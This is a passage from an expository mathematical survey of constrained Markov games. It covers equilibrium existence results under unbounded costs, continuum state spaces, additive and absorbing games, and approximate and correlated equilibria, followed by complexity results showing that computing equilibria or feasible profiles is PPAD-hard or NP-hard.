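Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's own proof does not use finite games. It considers only the frequencies that the fictitious single agent from the finite case can produce. Play always starts from the same distribution $\mu$, so for any number of steps $T$, some finite set of states contains the first $T$ steps with probability close to 1, whatever the policy. All later steps together have weight $\gamma^T$, so for large $T$ nearly all the weight of every frequency lies on the same finite set of states. The set of frequencies is therefore compact, and the rest of the fixed-point argument works.

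### Unbounded costs

In a queue, the natural cost is the number of customers waiting, which has no upper bound. Unbounded costs or rewards can leave even a single player without an optimal policy. Suppose an agent chooses an action from the compact set $\{0, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots\}$. Action $1/n$ leads with probability $1/n$ to a state that gives a one-time reward of $n-1$, and otherwise the task ends with no reward. Action 0 ends the task immediately. Ignoring discounting, action $1/n$ has expected reward $1 - 1/n$, so a larger $n$ is always better. But as $n$ grows, these actions converge to action 0, which earns nothing. The transition probabilities are continuous at 0 but the expected reward is not, because the reward grows as its probability shrinks.

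Jaśkiewicz and Nowak rule this out with a condition called uniform integrability. Let $w(s) \ge 1$ be a bound on the size of all rewards and costs in state $s$. They require that, as $k \to \infty$,

$$\sup_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^t w(s_t)\Big] \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[w(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{w(s_t) \ge k\}\big] \to 0 \ \text{ for each } t.$$

The first condition makes the distant future negligible, and the second makes very large values at any one time negligible. Each condition requires the same bound to hold for all policies. The example violates the second condition because, for any $k$, the agent can choose an $n$ so large that almost all of its expected reward comes from a reward above $k$.

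Earlier work used a condition due to Wessels that is easier to check. It requires the expected value of $w$ to grow by at most a factor $\beta$ per step, where $\beta\gamma < 1$. Together with mild continuity and starting conditions, this implies uniform integrability. Zhang and colleagues, who had already proved existence for some games with unbounded costs, needed such a bound for $w^2$. For a queue whose cost is its length, this means bounding the growth of the expected squared length, not just the expected length.

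How much the weaker condition helps depends on the game. In one of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's examples, an agent climbs through the states 1, 2, 3, … at a cost of at most 1 per step, and may stop at any time for a single cost that can grow with the height reached. The obvious choice of $w$ is 1 while climbing and $n$ in the $n$-th stopped state. This satisfies uniform integrability but not Wessels's condition, because stopping can multiply $w$ by an arbitrarily large factor. Setting $w(n) = n$ while climbing makes Wessels's condition hold for discount factors below 1/2, and adding a large enough constant to $w$ makes it hold for every discount factor. In this game, the weaker condition only removes the need to find a less obvious $w$. It does cover more cases in another example, which they cite from work on one-player problems. There, uniform integrability holds for every discount factor, but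 Wessels's condition holds only for those below 4/5.

To prove existence, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak truncate all rewards and costs at $\pm\sqrt m$ and solve the resulting bounded games. They also change the starting distribution and loosen the cost limits, as in the finite case. The extra starts have weight $1/m$, so they add at most $\sqrt m / m = 1/\sqrt m$ to any cost, which is the amount added to the cost limits. Uniform integrability makes the truncated costs converge to the true ones at the same rate for all policies, and the limit of the equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game.

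### Young measures

With a continuum of states, the set of policies itself becomes a problem, because a sequence of policies may have no subsequence that converges at almost every state. For example, suppose the state is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and the $n$-th policy chooses the $n$-th binary digit of the state as its action, 0 or 1. As $n$ grows, the policy switches between the two actions on ever finer intervals. With countably many states, every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges at every state.

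The usual remedy is to ask only for convergence on average. Fix a reference distribution $\rho$ on the states and treat two policies as the same if they differ only on a set of states with $\rho$-probability zero. The resulting objects are called Young measures. A sequence $\pi^n$ converges to $\pi$ if

$$\int \sum_{a} f(s,a)\, \pi^n(a \mid s)\, \rho(ds) \;\to\; \int \sum_{a} f(s,a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, \rho(ds)$$

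for every integrable function $f$ that is continuous in $a$ (with infinitely many actions, the sum becomes an integral). In this sense the binary-digit policies converge to a fair coin toss in every state, since on any interval of states they choose each action about half the time. The set of policies is now compact. For the definition to make sense in a game, play must never land on a set of $\rho$-probability zero, so the theorems assume that all transition probabilities have a density with respect to $\rho$.

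However, payoffs may no longer be continuous. Suppose two players both use the $n$-th binary-digit policy, and each earns 1 if their actions match. Their actions match in every state, so both earn 1 for every $n$. Each player's policy converges to a fair coin toss, but two independent coin tosses match only half the time, so at the limit both earn $\tfrac12$. The players' actions are perfectly correlated through the state for every $n$, and taking the limit of each policy separately loses this correlation. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) use an example of this type to show that costs can be discontinuous and that a limit of approximate equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

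### Additive rewards and transitions

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau restore continuity by considering games in which correlation makes no difference. With two players, they assume that

$$r_i(s,a_1,a_2) = r_i^1(s,a_1) + r_i^2(s,a_2), \qquad P(\cdot \mid s,a_1,a_2) = P_1(\cdot \mid s,a_1) + P_2(\cdot \mid s,a_2),$$

and that the costs split up like the rewards. Such games are known as ARAT games, for "additive reward, additive transition". The two parts of $P$ must add up to a probability distribution for every pair of actions, so the total weight of each part can depend only on the state. One can therefore picture the transitions as a lottery, with odds set by the current state, that decides whose action determines the next state.

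In an additive game, payoffs depend only on how often each player uses each action in each state, not on how the players' actions are paired. Payoffs are therefore continuous in the policies, and independent stationary policies can reproduce the payoffs of any correlated play. The players' frequencies then form a compact convex set, each player's payoff is linear in its own frequencies, and a fixed-point argument gives a stationary equilibrium under the Slater condition. No starting distribution can give positive probability to every state in a continuum, so Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau begin with distributions that give positive probability to every set with positive $\rho$-probability, and obtain the general case as a limit.

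Additivity is a strong assumption for the applications that motivate constrained games. A car's fuel use is additive because it depends only on that car's own action, but the costs of a collision or a meeting in the corridor are not, because they depend on both players.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's result also has a technical gap, because two of its assumptions can't both hold for an interval with the uniform distribution. It assumes that countably many sets generate all the measurable sets of states, and that every subset of a set of probability zero is measurable. Countably many sets generate at most as many measurable sets as there are real numbers, but the Cantor set, which has probability zero, has more subsets than that. Their later theorem on absorbing games drops the second assumption and still covers additive discounted games.

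### Games that end

That later theorem is in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, which uses undiscounted sums instead of discounted ones. An undiscounted sum can be infinite, so the game must eventually reach a set of states that it never leaves and where there are no further rewards or costs. Let $T$ be the time when the game reaches this set. The occupancy measure now counts expected visits before $T$, and its total weight is the expected duration $\mathbb{E}[T]$ instead of 1.

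If the expected duration is finite for every strategy, including strategies that correlate the players' actions, then a single bound holds for all of them. Otherwise there would be strategies $\pi^0, \pi^1, \pi^2, \dots$ where $\pi^k$ has an expected duration of at least $2^k$. If the players jointly drew $\pi^k$ with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ at the start and then followed it, the expected duration would be at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \dots$, which is infinite.

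A common bound is not enough for compactness, however. Change the earlier one-player example so that action $1/n$ leads with probability $1/n$ to a chain of $n$ further steps, and otherwise ends the game. The expected number of further steps is 1 for every $n$, but it is 0 for the limiting action 0, so some of the expected time disappears in the limit. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau therefore require the game to be uniformly absorbing:

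$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\max(T-n,\,0)\big] = 0.$$

They prove that, under their other assumptions, the set of occupancy measures is compact if and only if this condition holds. A discounted game always satisfies it, since discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to ending the game with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.

To prove existence, they also assume the Slater condition and that the average rewards, costs and transitions vary continuously with the players' policies in the sense of Young measures. The binary-digit example shows that this continuity can fail. Continuity holds if there are countably many states or if the game is additive, the only two general cases the paper gives.

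### A game with no stationary equilibrium

Some such restriction is necessary, because Levy and McLennan constructed a discounted game without constraints that has no stationary Nash equilibrium. As Jaśkiewicz and Nowak describe it, the game has eight players with finitely many actions each, and its states are the numbers from 0 to 1. All transitions have a density with respect to a distribution $\eta_1$ that puts half its weight on the state 1 and spreads the other half evenly over the interval.

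Adding a cost that is always 0 and a limit of 1 gives a constrained game that trivially satisfies the Slater condition. Levy and McLennan show that no stationary profile is an equilibrium from every starting state, but an equilibrium of a constrained game only has to be one for the given starting distribution, so their result does not by itself rule out a stationary equilibrium. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak rule it out by starting the game from $\eta_1$. If a stationary profile were an equilibrium from there, every player would be acting optimally in all states except a set of $\eta_1$-probability zero. Play never moves into that set, so one could change the policies there to an equilibrium of the one-step game in each state without affecting anything elsewhere. The new profile would be an equilibrium from every starting state, which contradicts Levy and McLennan's result.

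The existence theorems avoid this counterexample in different ways:

- Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak in 2021, assume countably many states, while the counterexample has a continuum.
- Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's theorem for discounted games assumes additivity. The counterexample can't be additive, because it would then have a stationary equilibrium.
- Their theorem for absorbing games assumes continuity in the policies. It covers discounted games, so the counterexample must violate this assumption.

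### Approximate equilibria

Without additivity, stationary approximate equilibria still exist. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove this in their 2022 paper by sorting the states into countably many cells. All states in a cell have nearly the same rewards, costs and transition probabilities for every choice of actions. They need not be close to each other, so rewards and costs can jump between nearby states. Treating each cell as a single state gives a game with countably many states, which has a stationary equilibrium by the 2021 theorem. In the original game, the players use that equilibrium's action probabilities for a cell at every state in the cell.

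If the differences within a cell are at most $h$, and rewards and costs are at most $b$ in size, this changes every discounted payoff by at most

$$e = \frac{h\,(1-\gamma+b\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the bound is $10h$, so keeping payoffs within 0.01 requires cells with $h = 0.001$.

The resulting profile may exceed the limits slightly. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak describe as open the question of whether approximate equilibria that meet the limits exactly always exist. If the players have a common margin $\zeta$, tightening the limits shows that they do. Suppose we solve the game on cells with each limit lowered by $e$, where $2e < \zeta$. The solution then meets the true limits. A deviation that meets the true limits may exceed them by up to $e$ in the game on cells, but mixing in a slack policy with weight $2e/\zeta$ brings it below the lowered limits. This changes the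 deviator's reward by an amount proportional to $e/\zeta$, so the possible gain from a permitted deviation vanishes as the cells get finer.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that the Slater condition guarantees a common margin in two-player games. The question therefore remains open only for games with three or more players in which the margins can become arbitrarily small.

### Weak correlated equilibria

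Instead of accepting a small error, one can let the players correlate their actions. In a weak correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Moulin and Vial, a mediator draws a joint action in each state. Each player decides beforehand whether to accept these draws or to play its own strategy, and a player who accepts can't change its action after the draw. If one player opts out, the others still follow the mediator, but the deviator's actions are now independent of theirs. The profile is an equilibrium if no player gains by opting out in favour of a strategy that meets its constraints. (For one-shot games, the same concept is also called a coarse correlated equilibrium.)

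Jaśkiewicz and Nowak obtain such an equilibrium from approximate equilibria with ever smaller errors. They take the limit of the joint action probabilities rather than of each player's policy separately, which preserves the correlation that separate limits lose. In the matching example, the joint limit corresponds to a mediator who draws "both 0" or "both 1" with probability $\tfrac12$ each. Both players earn 1, while a player who opted out would match the other only half the time. Payoffs are continuous under this kind of convergence, so the limit meets the constraints exactly and no player gains from a permitted deviation. The proof does need the common margin $\zeta$.

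In an additive game the correlation is irrelevant, so each player can use its own part of the mediator's distribution. The result is an ordinary stationary Nash equilibrium. This gives a second proof of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's theorem for games in which the available actions don't depend on the state.

Other results for unconstrained games use public signals, which all players observe before they act. These results rely on Bellman's equation, which is not enough when there are constraints, so Jaśkiewicz and Nowak expect them to be hard to extend to constrained games.

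| Source | States | Payoff criterion | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma (2006) | Countable | Discounted, bounded | Slater; few long jumps | Stationary Nash equilibrium |
| Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021) | Countable | Discounted, possibly unbounded | Slater; uniform integrability | Stationary Nash equilibrium |
| Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2022) | General | Discounted, bounded | Slater; transition densities; additivity | Stationary Nash equilibrium |
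| *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2024) | General | Total until the game ends, bounded | Slater; transition densities; uniform absorption; continuity in the policies | Stationary Nash equilibrium |
| Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) | General | Discounted, bounded | Transition densities | Stationary approximate equilibrium, with limits exceeded by at most ε |
| Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) | General | Discounted, bounded | Transition densities; common margin | Stationary weak correlated equilibrium |
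| Levy and McLennan | Interval from 0 to 1 | Discounted, bounded | Transition densities; no constraints | Example with no stationary Nash equilibrium |

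## Why computing an equilibrium is hard

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no quick way to find it. If the players take turns best-responding, their strategies can cycle. In the corridor with $\delta = 0.1$ and a limit on player 1 alone, suppose player 2 always enters. Player 1's best response is to enter with probability 0.1. Player 2 then stays out, player 1 responds by always entering, and player 2 goes back to always entering. Play never comes near the only stationary equilibrium, $(0.5, 0.2)$.

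Searching every possible strategy profile takes too long. Two players with three actions in each of ten states have 40 free probabilities between them, and a grid with steps of 0.01 divides the possible profiles into more than $10^{70}$ cells. Games without constraints also have this problem, but with constraints it can be hard to find even one profile that satisfies them all.

### Following a path to its end

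A cleverer search comes from proofs of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a continuous map from a triangle to itself, the search cuts the triangle into many small ones and colours each corner red, blue or green according to the direction in which the map moves it. A side with one red end and one blue end counts as a door. A small triangle with all three colours has one door, and every other small triangle has two doors or none. With a suitable colouring of the boundary, only one door leads outside. A walk that enters there and keeps going through doors can never get stuck in a two-door triangle, return to an earlier triangle or leave, so it ends in a triangle with all three colours. The map moves the corners of this triangle in conflicting directions. Because the map is continuous, it can do this in a small triangle only if it hardly moves the corners, so they are approximate fixed points.

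The walk always succeeds, but it may pass through a large share of the small triangles first. The End-of-the-Line problem generalizes this search. Its input is two short programs, $S$ and $P$, that each map $n$-bit strings to $n$-bit strings. The strings are the points of a graph, which has an arrow from $u$ to $v$ if $S(u) = v$ and $P(v) = u$. Each point has at most one arrow going out and at most one coming in, so the graph consists of separate paths, loops and isolated points. The string of all zeros has an arrow going out and none coming in. The task is to find any other point that starts or ends a path.

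Such a point must exist, since the path from the all-zero string has to end somewhere. But the path can have up to $2^n$ points. For $n = 100$, a computer that checks a billion points per second could need 40 trillion years to follow it.

PPAD is the class of search problems that translate efficiently into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives finding a Nash equilibrium as the best-known PPAD-complete problem, and lists market equilibria and envy-free cake division as other examples. Most complexity theorists believe that no algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, but nobody has proved this.

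Any end counts as a solution. Requiring the end of the particular path that starts at the all-zero string would make the problem PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe to be much harder still. NP-hardness, the more familiar sign of difficulty, suits yes-or-no questions. It is of little use here because the answer to "does this matrix game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

### Hardness that constrained games inherit

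When a constrained Markov game has a single state, with every cost always 0 and every limit 1, the limits never bind and the stationary equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of an ordinary matrix game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and later work extended the result to two players. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws the same conclusion for stationary equilibria of stochastic games in general. These one-state games satisfy even the strong Slater condition, so guaranteeing that an equilibrium exists does not make it easy to find.

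The hardness results concern approximate equilibria, because with three or more players the probabilities in an exact equilibrium can be irrational. In an approximate equilibrium, usually no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, where $\varepsilon$ may shrink as the game grows, but no faster than $1/n^c$ for a game of size $n$ and some constant $c$.

Without constraints, the problem stays in PPAD even when the game has more states. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a stationary profile that is an equilibrium from every starting state.

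States do make a difference for coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws the joint actions and no player gains by opting out beforehand. In a matrix game, a linear program finds one. In a Markov game, the mediator can use a stationary rule, which draws from the same distribution at every visit to a state. Several papers showed that finding an equilibrium with such a rule is PPAD-hard with two players. They used games in which only one player acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate. Every coarse correlated equilibrium then amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find.

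*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) proved hardness for games in which this shortcut is unavailable. In these games, both players affect the rewards, but one player, the controller, determines all the transitions. The proof shows how a game can carry out a computation. It starts from the problem of finding values that are consistent with every gate in a logic circuit, which may contain loops. If a NOT gate feeds into itself, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent, so a node may also be "undecided". Another type of gate ensures that making every node undecided is not always a solution. Finding consistent values for such circuits is PPAD-complete.

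Each node of the circuit becomes a state in which both players choose 0 or 1. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller. The controller earns 1 whenever the second player chooses 1, so the controller's own choice affects its payoff only by influencing the next state. A node has value 1 if the second player chooses 1 there with probability at least 3/4, and value 0 if this probability is at most 1/4.

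Suppose node $v$ should be the opposite of node $u$. In the state for $v$, the controller's action 0 leads to the state for $u$, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2. The discount factor is 1/16, so nearly all of a state's value comes from its immediate reward. If $u$ is 0, its state is worth at most

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{19}{64}$$

to the controller. This is less than 1/2, so the controller chooses 1 at $v$, and the second player copies it. If $u$ is 1, its state is worth at least $\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac{45}{64}$, so both choose 0 at $v$. The other gates work in a similar way with different final values.

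These incentives survive small errors. Wherever a gate requires a definite output, the two next states differ in value by at least 1/256. A controller that chose the worse action with probability above 1/16 could therefore gain more than

$$\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac1{256} = \tfrac{1}{65536}$$

by switching, where one factor of 1/16 comes from discounting. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is thus PPAD-hard for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/65536, even with two actions per player.

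This constant applies to the "perfect" version, in which no player may gain from any starting state. A constrained equilibrium only has to hold from the given starting distribution, so the "non-perfect" version is the closer comparison. Farina and colleagues prove hardness for it when $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the size of the game. For a constant $\varepsilon$, their proof relies on an unproved conjecture that it is PPAD-hard even to satisfy all but a small constant fraction of a circuit's gates.

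The hardness depends on requiring the mediator's rule to be stationary. Without constraints, a mediator whose rule depends on time is easy to compute by working backwards from a distant horizon. In single-controller games, it is also easy to find a mediator that draws one pair of stationary policies at the start and recommends it for the whole game. Such a mediator can correlate its recommendations across states, which a stationary rule cannot do.

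### Learning independently

In matrix games, players who learn from experience can approach a type of equilibrium without anyone having to compute it. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight than the player did. Simple learning rules make the average regret go to zero, and if everybody uses one, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

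Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that the fast low-regret learning possible in matrix games does not carry over to Markov games. If all players learn independently with low regret, their play over time forms a coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes a modest number of profiles, and the players randomise independently within each profile. Foster and colleagues turn any matrix game into a Markov game in which such a mixture yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. Fast low-regret learning would therefore solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. The result holds for two players with Markov policies. It also holds for three players with history-dependent policies, under the further assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems quickly. Both results apply even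 if a central computer knows the game and chooses all the policies.

When the players do not know the game in advance, the number of episodes they must play grows exponentially with the number of players. The proof of this result needs no assumption about PPAD.

In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) give a learning algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound for discounted games. They assume that End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time, which is stronger than assuming it takes more than polynomial time. Under this assumption, independent learners cannot reach an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows like $N^{\log N}$ instead of a fixed power of the size $N$, so it is slow for large games but still far faster than an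 exponential-time algorithm.

All these results are about games without constraints. They apply to constrained games because limits that never bind change nothing.

### Is the constrained problem PPAD-complete?

Finding an equilibrium in a constrained Markov game is PPAD-hard, for the reasons just given, and Jordan and Kamgarpour claim only this. The problem is commonly described as PPAD-complete, which would also require it to be in PPAD. That description is false for constrained Markov games in general, because every problem in PPAD has a solution for every input, and some constrained games, such as the individual corridor at $\delta = 0$ and rock–paper–scissors with a required share of draws, have no stationary equilibrium.

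It may well be true for games that satisfy the Slater condition. Turning the existence proof for these games into a reduction to End-of-the-Line requires showing that the players' best responses do not change too abruptly when the other players' policies change. By the mixing argument, a player's responses can change more sharply the smaller its margin is, so the problem statement would have to include the margin, either as part of the input or through a lower bound. There seems to be no published proof that does this for constrained Markov games.

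### Finding a feasible profile

If one drops the Slater condition, the first difficulty is to satisfy the limits at all. For players who can correlate their actions, this is a linear program over the occupancy measures $\nu(s,a_1,a_2)$ of joint policies. For players who randomise independently, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write down the extra condition that $\nu$ has to meet. With two players it is

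$$\nu(s,a_1,a_2)\,\nu(s) = \nu(s,a_1)\,\nu(s,a_2) \quad \text{for all } s, a_1, a_2,$$

where $\nu(s)$, $\nu(s,a_1)$ and $\nu(s,a_2)$ are sums of $\nu$ over the missing actions. These equations are quadratic, and their solutions do not form a convex set. Chen and colleagues remark that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for problems of this kind and that they are probably NP-complete, but do not prove hardness for constrained games.

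A short proof is possible. It uses the fact that two independent coins can agree every time only if neither is random. Let the game start in one of $n$ states, each with probability $1/n$. Both players choose yes or no, and play then moves to a final state with no further rewards or costs. In state $k$, player 1 chooses yes with probability $p_k$ and player 2 with probability $q_k$, so they disagree with probability

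$$d_k = p_k(1-q_k) + (1-p_k)\,q_k.$$

Give each state a whole number $w_k$ as its weight, pick a target $W$, and impose two shared constraints:

$$\sum_k w_k p_k \ge W, \qquad \sum_k w_k p_k + \sum_k d_k \le W.$$

Both constraints limit expected discounted costs, and are multiplied by $n/(1-\gamma)$ to make them easier to read. Together they force every $d_k$ to be zero, so in each state either both players always choose yes or both always choose no, and the weights of the yes states add up to exactly $W$. Conversely, any set of weights with this sum gives a feasible profile. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Deciding whether independent players can satisfy the two constraints is therefore NP-hard.

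With weights 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the players can choose yes in the first and third states. With a target of 10, no such choice works, because no selection of these weights adds up to 10. A mediator could still meet this target by tossing a biased coin in each state and telling both players yes with probability 5/8 and no otherwise. The players would always agree, and the expected weight would be $\tfrac58 \cdot 16 = 10$.

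The second player in this construction serves only to keep the first from randomising. The same trick works for any constrained Markov decision process. If we add a player who must always agree with the original agent, the feasible policies are those in which the agent acts deterministically in every state that play reaches. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) states that finding a feasible deterministic policy for one agent is hard for both finite and infinite horizons. Finding a feasible policy for two agents is therefore also hard, even when they may randomise.

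Subset-sum is hard only when the weights have many digits, so one might suspect that a little tolerance would make the difficulty disappear. In general it does not. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", with three different variables in each. Let there be one state per variable, where yes means "true". Require that the $d_k$ add up to at most 1/4, and that for each clause the expected number of its true literals, according to player 1's choices, is at least 1/2. For the clause above, this means

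$$p_1 + (1-p_2) + p_3 \ge \tfrac12.$$

If some assignment makes the whole formula true, the players can both follow it. They then never disagree, and each clause has at least one true literal, so they meet every limit with slack. Conversely, if the players have a feasible profile, rounding each $p_k$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes the formula true. If rounding made all three literals of a clause false, each would have been true with probability at most $d_k$ for its state $k$, because $d_k$ is at least the smaller of $p_k$ and $1-p_k$. The expected number of true literals in that clause would then be at most 1/4, which breaks its limit. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish games with a profile that meets every limit with slack from games with no feasible profile, even when all the numbers involved are small. A mediator could again toss one fair coin per state for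 both players, which gives no disagreement and an expected 1.5 true literals in every clause.

With a single shared constraint, feasibility is easy to check by finding the profile with the lowest cost and comparing that cost with the limit. Minimising one cost is an unconstrained team problem, which, as Chen and colleagues note, always has a deterministic solution, and dynamic programming finds it. Deterministic players are independent, so the quadratic equations add no difficulty. But maximising a shared reward under one constraint is still NP-hard. The subset-sum game shows this if we remove its first constraint and make $\sum_k w_k p_k$ the reward. The players can all choose no, which is feasible if $W \ge 0$, but they can achieve a reward of $W$ only if some of the weights add up to $W$.

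This easy case depends on players seeing the current state. Jordan and Kamgarpour consider players who choose points from arbitrary convex sets, where a single constraint can make feasibility hard to decide. Suppose the constraint requires a bilinear function, one that is linear in each player's choice separately, to reach some target. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) states that if each player chooses a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, deciding whether they can reach the target is NP-complete, even with a constant gap between the yes and no cases. Jordan and Kamgarpour credit the hardness of feasibility to Hans Witsenhausen's *A simple bilinear optimization problem* (1986). That attribution needs checking, because a published summary of Witsenhausen's paper describes maximising the scalar product of two vectors that each lie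 in a ball, with an analysis for the plane, and mentions no hardness result.

Deciding whether a game with shared constraints has an equilibrium is NP-hard because deciding whether it has a feasible profile is NP-hard, and when all rewards are zero, every feasible profile is an equilibrium. The problem remains NP-hard for games in which the players have a common reward, since any such game with a feasible stationary profile has an equilibrium. Algorithms for these games can avoid this obstacle by starting from a profile already known to be feasible, as Jordan and Kamgarpour assume for theirs.

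### Zero-sum games lose their advantage

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Without constraints, a linear program finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game, all equilibria give the same payoffs, and it makes no difference which player commits first. All three properties can fail when the players have individual constraints that depend on both players' strategies, even if the Slater condition holds.

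To see this, take any two-player matrix game, zero-sum or not, with payoffs $A(a_1,a_2)$ for player 1 and $B(a_1,a_2)$ for player 2. Build a one-state constrained game with the same actions in which both rewards are always zero. Player 1 must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(i,a_2) - A(a_1,a_2)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for each action } i,$$

and player 2 must satisfy the matching constraints for $B$. The quantity inside the expectation depends only on the two actions, so it is an ordinary cost. Player 1's constraints require it to be within $\varepsilon$ of a best response in the original game. It always has an exact best response, which leaves a margin of $\varepsilon$ on every constraint, and so does player 2. The Slater condition therefore holds and an equilibrium exists. But the equilibria of the new game are precisely the $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibria of the original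 one, and finding those is PPAD-hard.

The new game is trivially zero-sum, and the players now conflict only through the constraints. Every feasible profile is an equilibrium in this game, so the example also shows that finding a feasible profile is PPAD-hard even under the Slater condition. Deciding whether one exists is trivial, because the condition guarantees it.

Jordan and Kamgarpour report a hardness result for a broader class, zero-sum games whose objective is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. They credit it to Daskalakis and colleagues (2021) and Martino Bernasconi and colleagues (2024). The result requires the two players to have different constraints. If both players have the same constraints and the feasible profiles form a convex set, standard methods still work.

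*Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang, 2021) studies a related problem in which the players move in order. One player chooses $x$ to make $f(x,y)$ small, and the other then chooses $y$ to make it large, subject to linear constraints that involve both $x$ and $y$. The paper proves that solving this problem is NP-hard in general, even when $f$ is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$. Without the coupled constraints, that case would be very easy. The result is not about Nash equilibria, because the first player anticipates how its choice will restrict the second.

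Moving first can never help a player in a zero-sum game without coupled constraints, but it can help when the constraints are coupled. Suppose the minimising player chooses $x$ and the maximising player chooses $y$, both between 0 and 1, with $x + y \le 1$ and $f(x,y) = y$. If the minimising player moves first, it chooses $x = 1$, which leaves only $y = 0$. If the maximising player moves first, it chooses $y = 1$. In both cases the first mover uses up the common capacity and gets its best possible value of $f$. If the players move at the same time and share the constraint, every point with $x + y = 1$ is a Nash equilibrium, and the value of $f$ at these points ranges from 0 to 1.

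### Equilibria with payoffs in a given range

Complexity theorists also use "constrained" for a different problem, which is to decide whether a game without limits on the players' behaviour has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. The range only selects among equilibria, whereas the limits in a constrained Markov game restrict what a player may do when deviating.

The corridor shows the difference. Without any limit, player 1 always enters, and so player 2 does too. This is the only stationary equilibrium, and the players are certain to meet, so no stationary equilibrium keeps the probability of meeting at or below 0.1. But if player 1 is required to keep that probability at or below 0.1, the profile $(0.5, 0.2)$ is a constrained equilibrium, because player 1 cannot enter more often without exceeding the limit.

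Selecting equilibria by their payoffs is NP-hard even in two-player matrix games. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) prove this in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* by turning a logical formula with $n$ variables into a game. Each player chooses a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause, or a fallback action $f$. If both choose literals that do not contradict each other, each player gets 1. A player who chooses $f$ gets 1 if the other player chooses anything else and 0 if the other also chooses $f$. A player who chooses anything else against $f$ gets −2. Both players choosing $f$ is therefore always an equilibrium, with payoff 0.

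If some assignment makes the formula true, there is a better equilibrium in which both players name each of the assignment's $n$ true literals with probability $1/n$ and earn 1. A player who names a variable when the opponent names a literal earns 2, or $2-n$ if the literal belongs to that variable. So if a player named the literals of some variable with total probability less than $1/n$, the opponent could earn more than 1 by naming that variable. Clauses work the same way, so if an assignment left some clause without a true literal, a player could earn 2 by naming that clause. The game therefore has an equilibrium with payoff 1 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. By the same construction, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or whether it has an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a particular action.

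Finding an equilibrium that meets extra conditions can remain hard when approximation is allowed. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2017), in *Computing Constrained Approximate Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, study games in which many players interact in pairs along a network. For each of nine natural conditions on the equilibrium, they show that deciding whether any approximate equilibrium satisfies it is NP-hard, even when every player has at most three neighbours and seven strategies.

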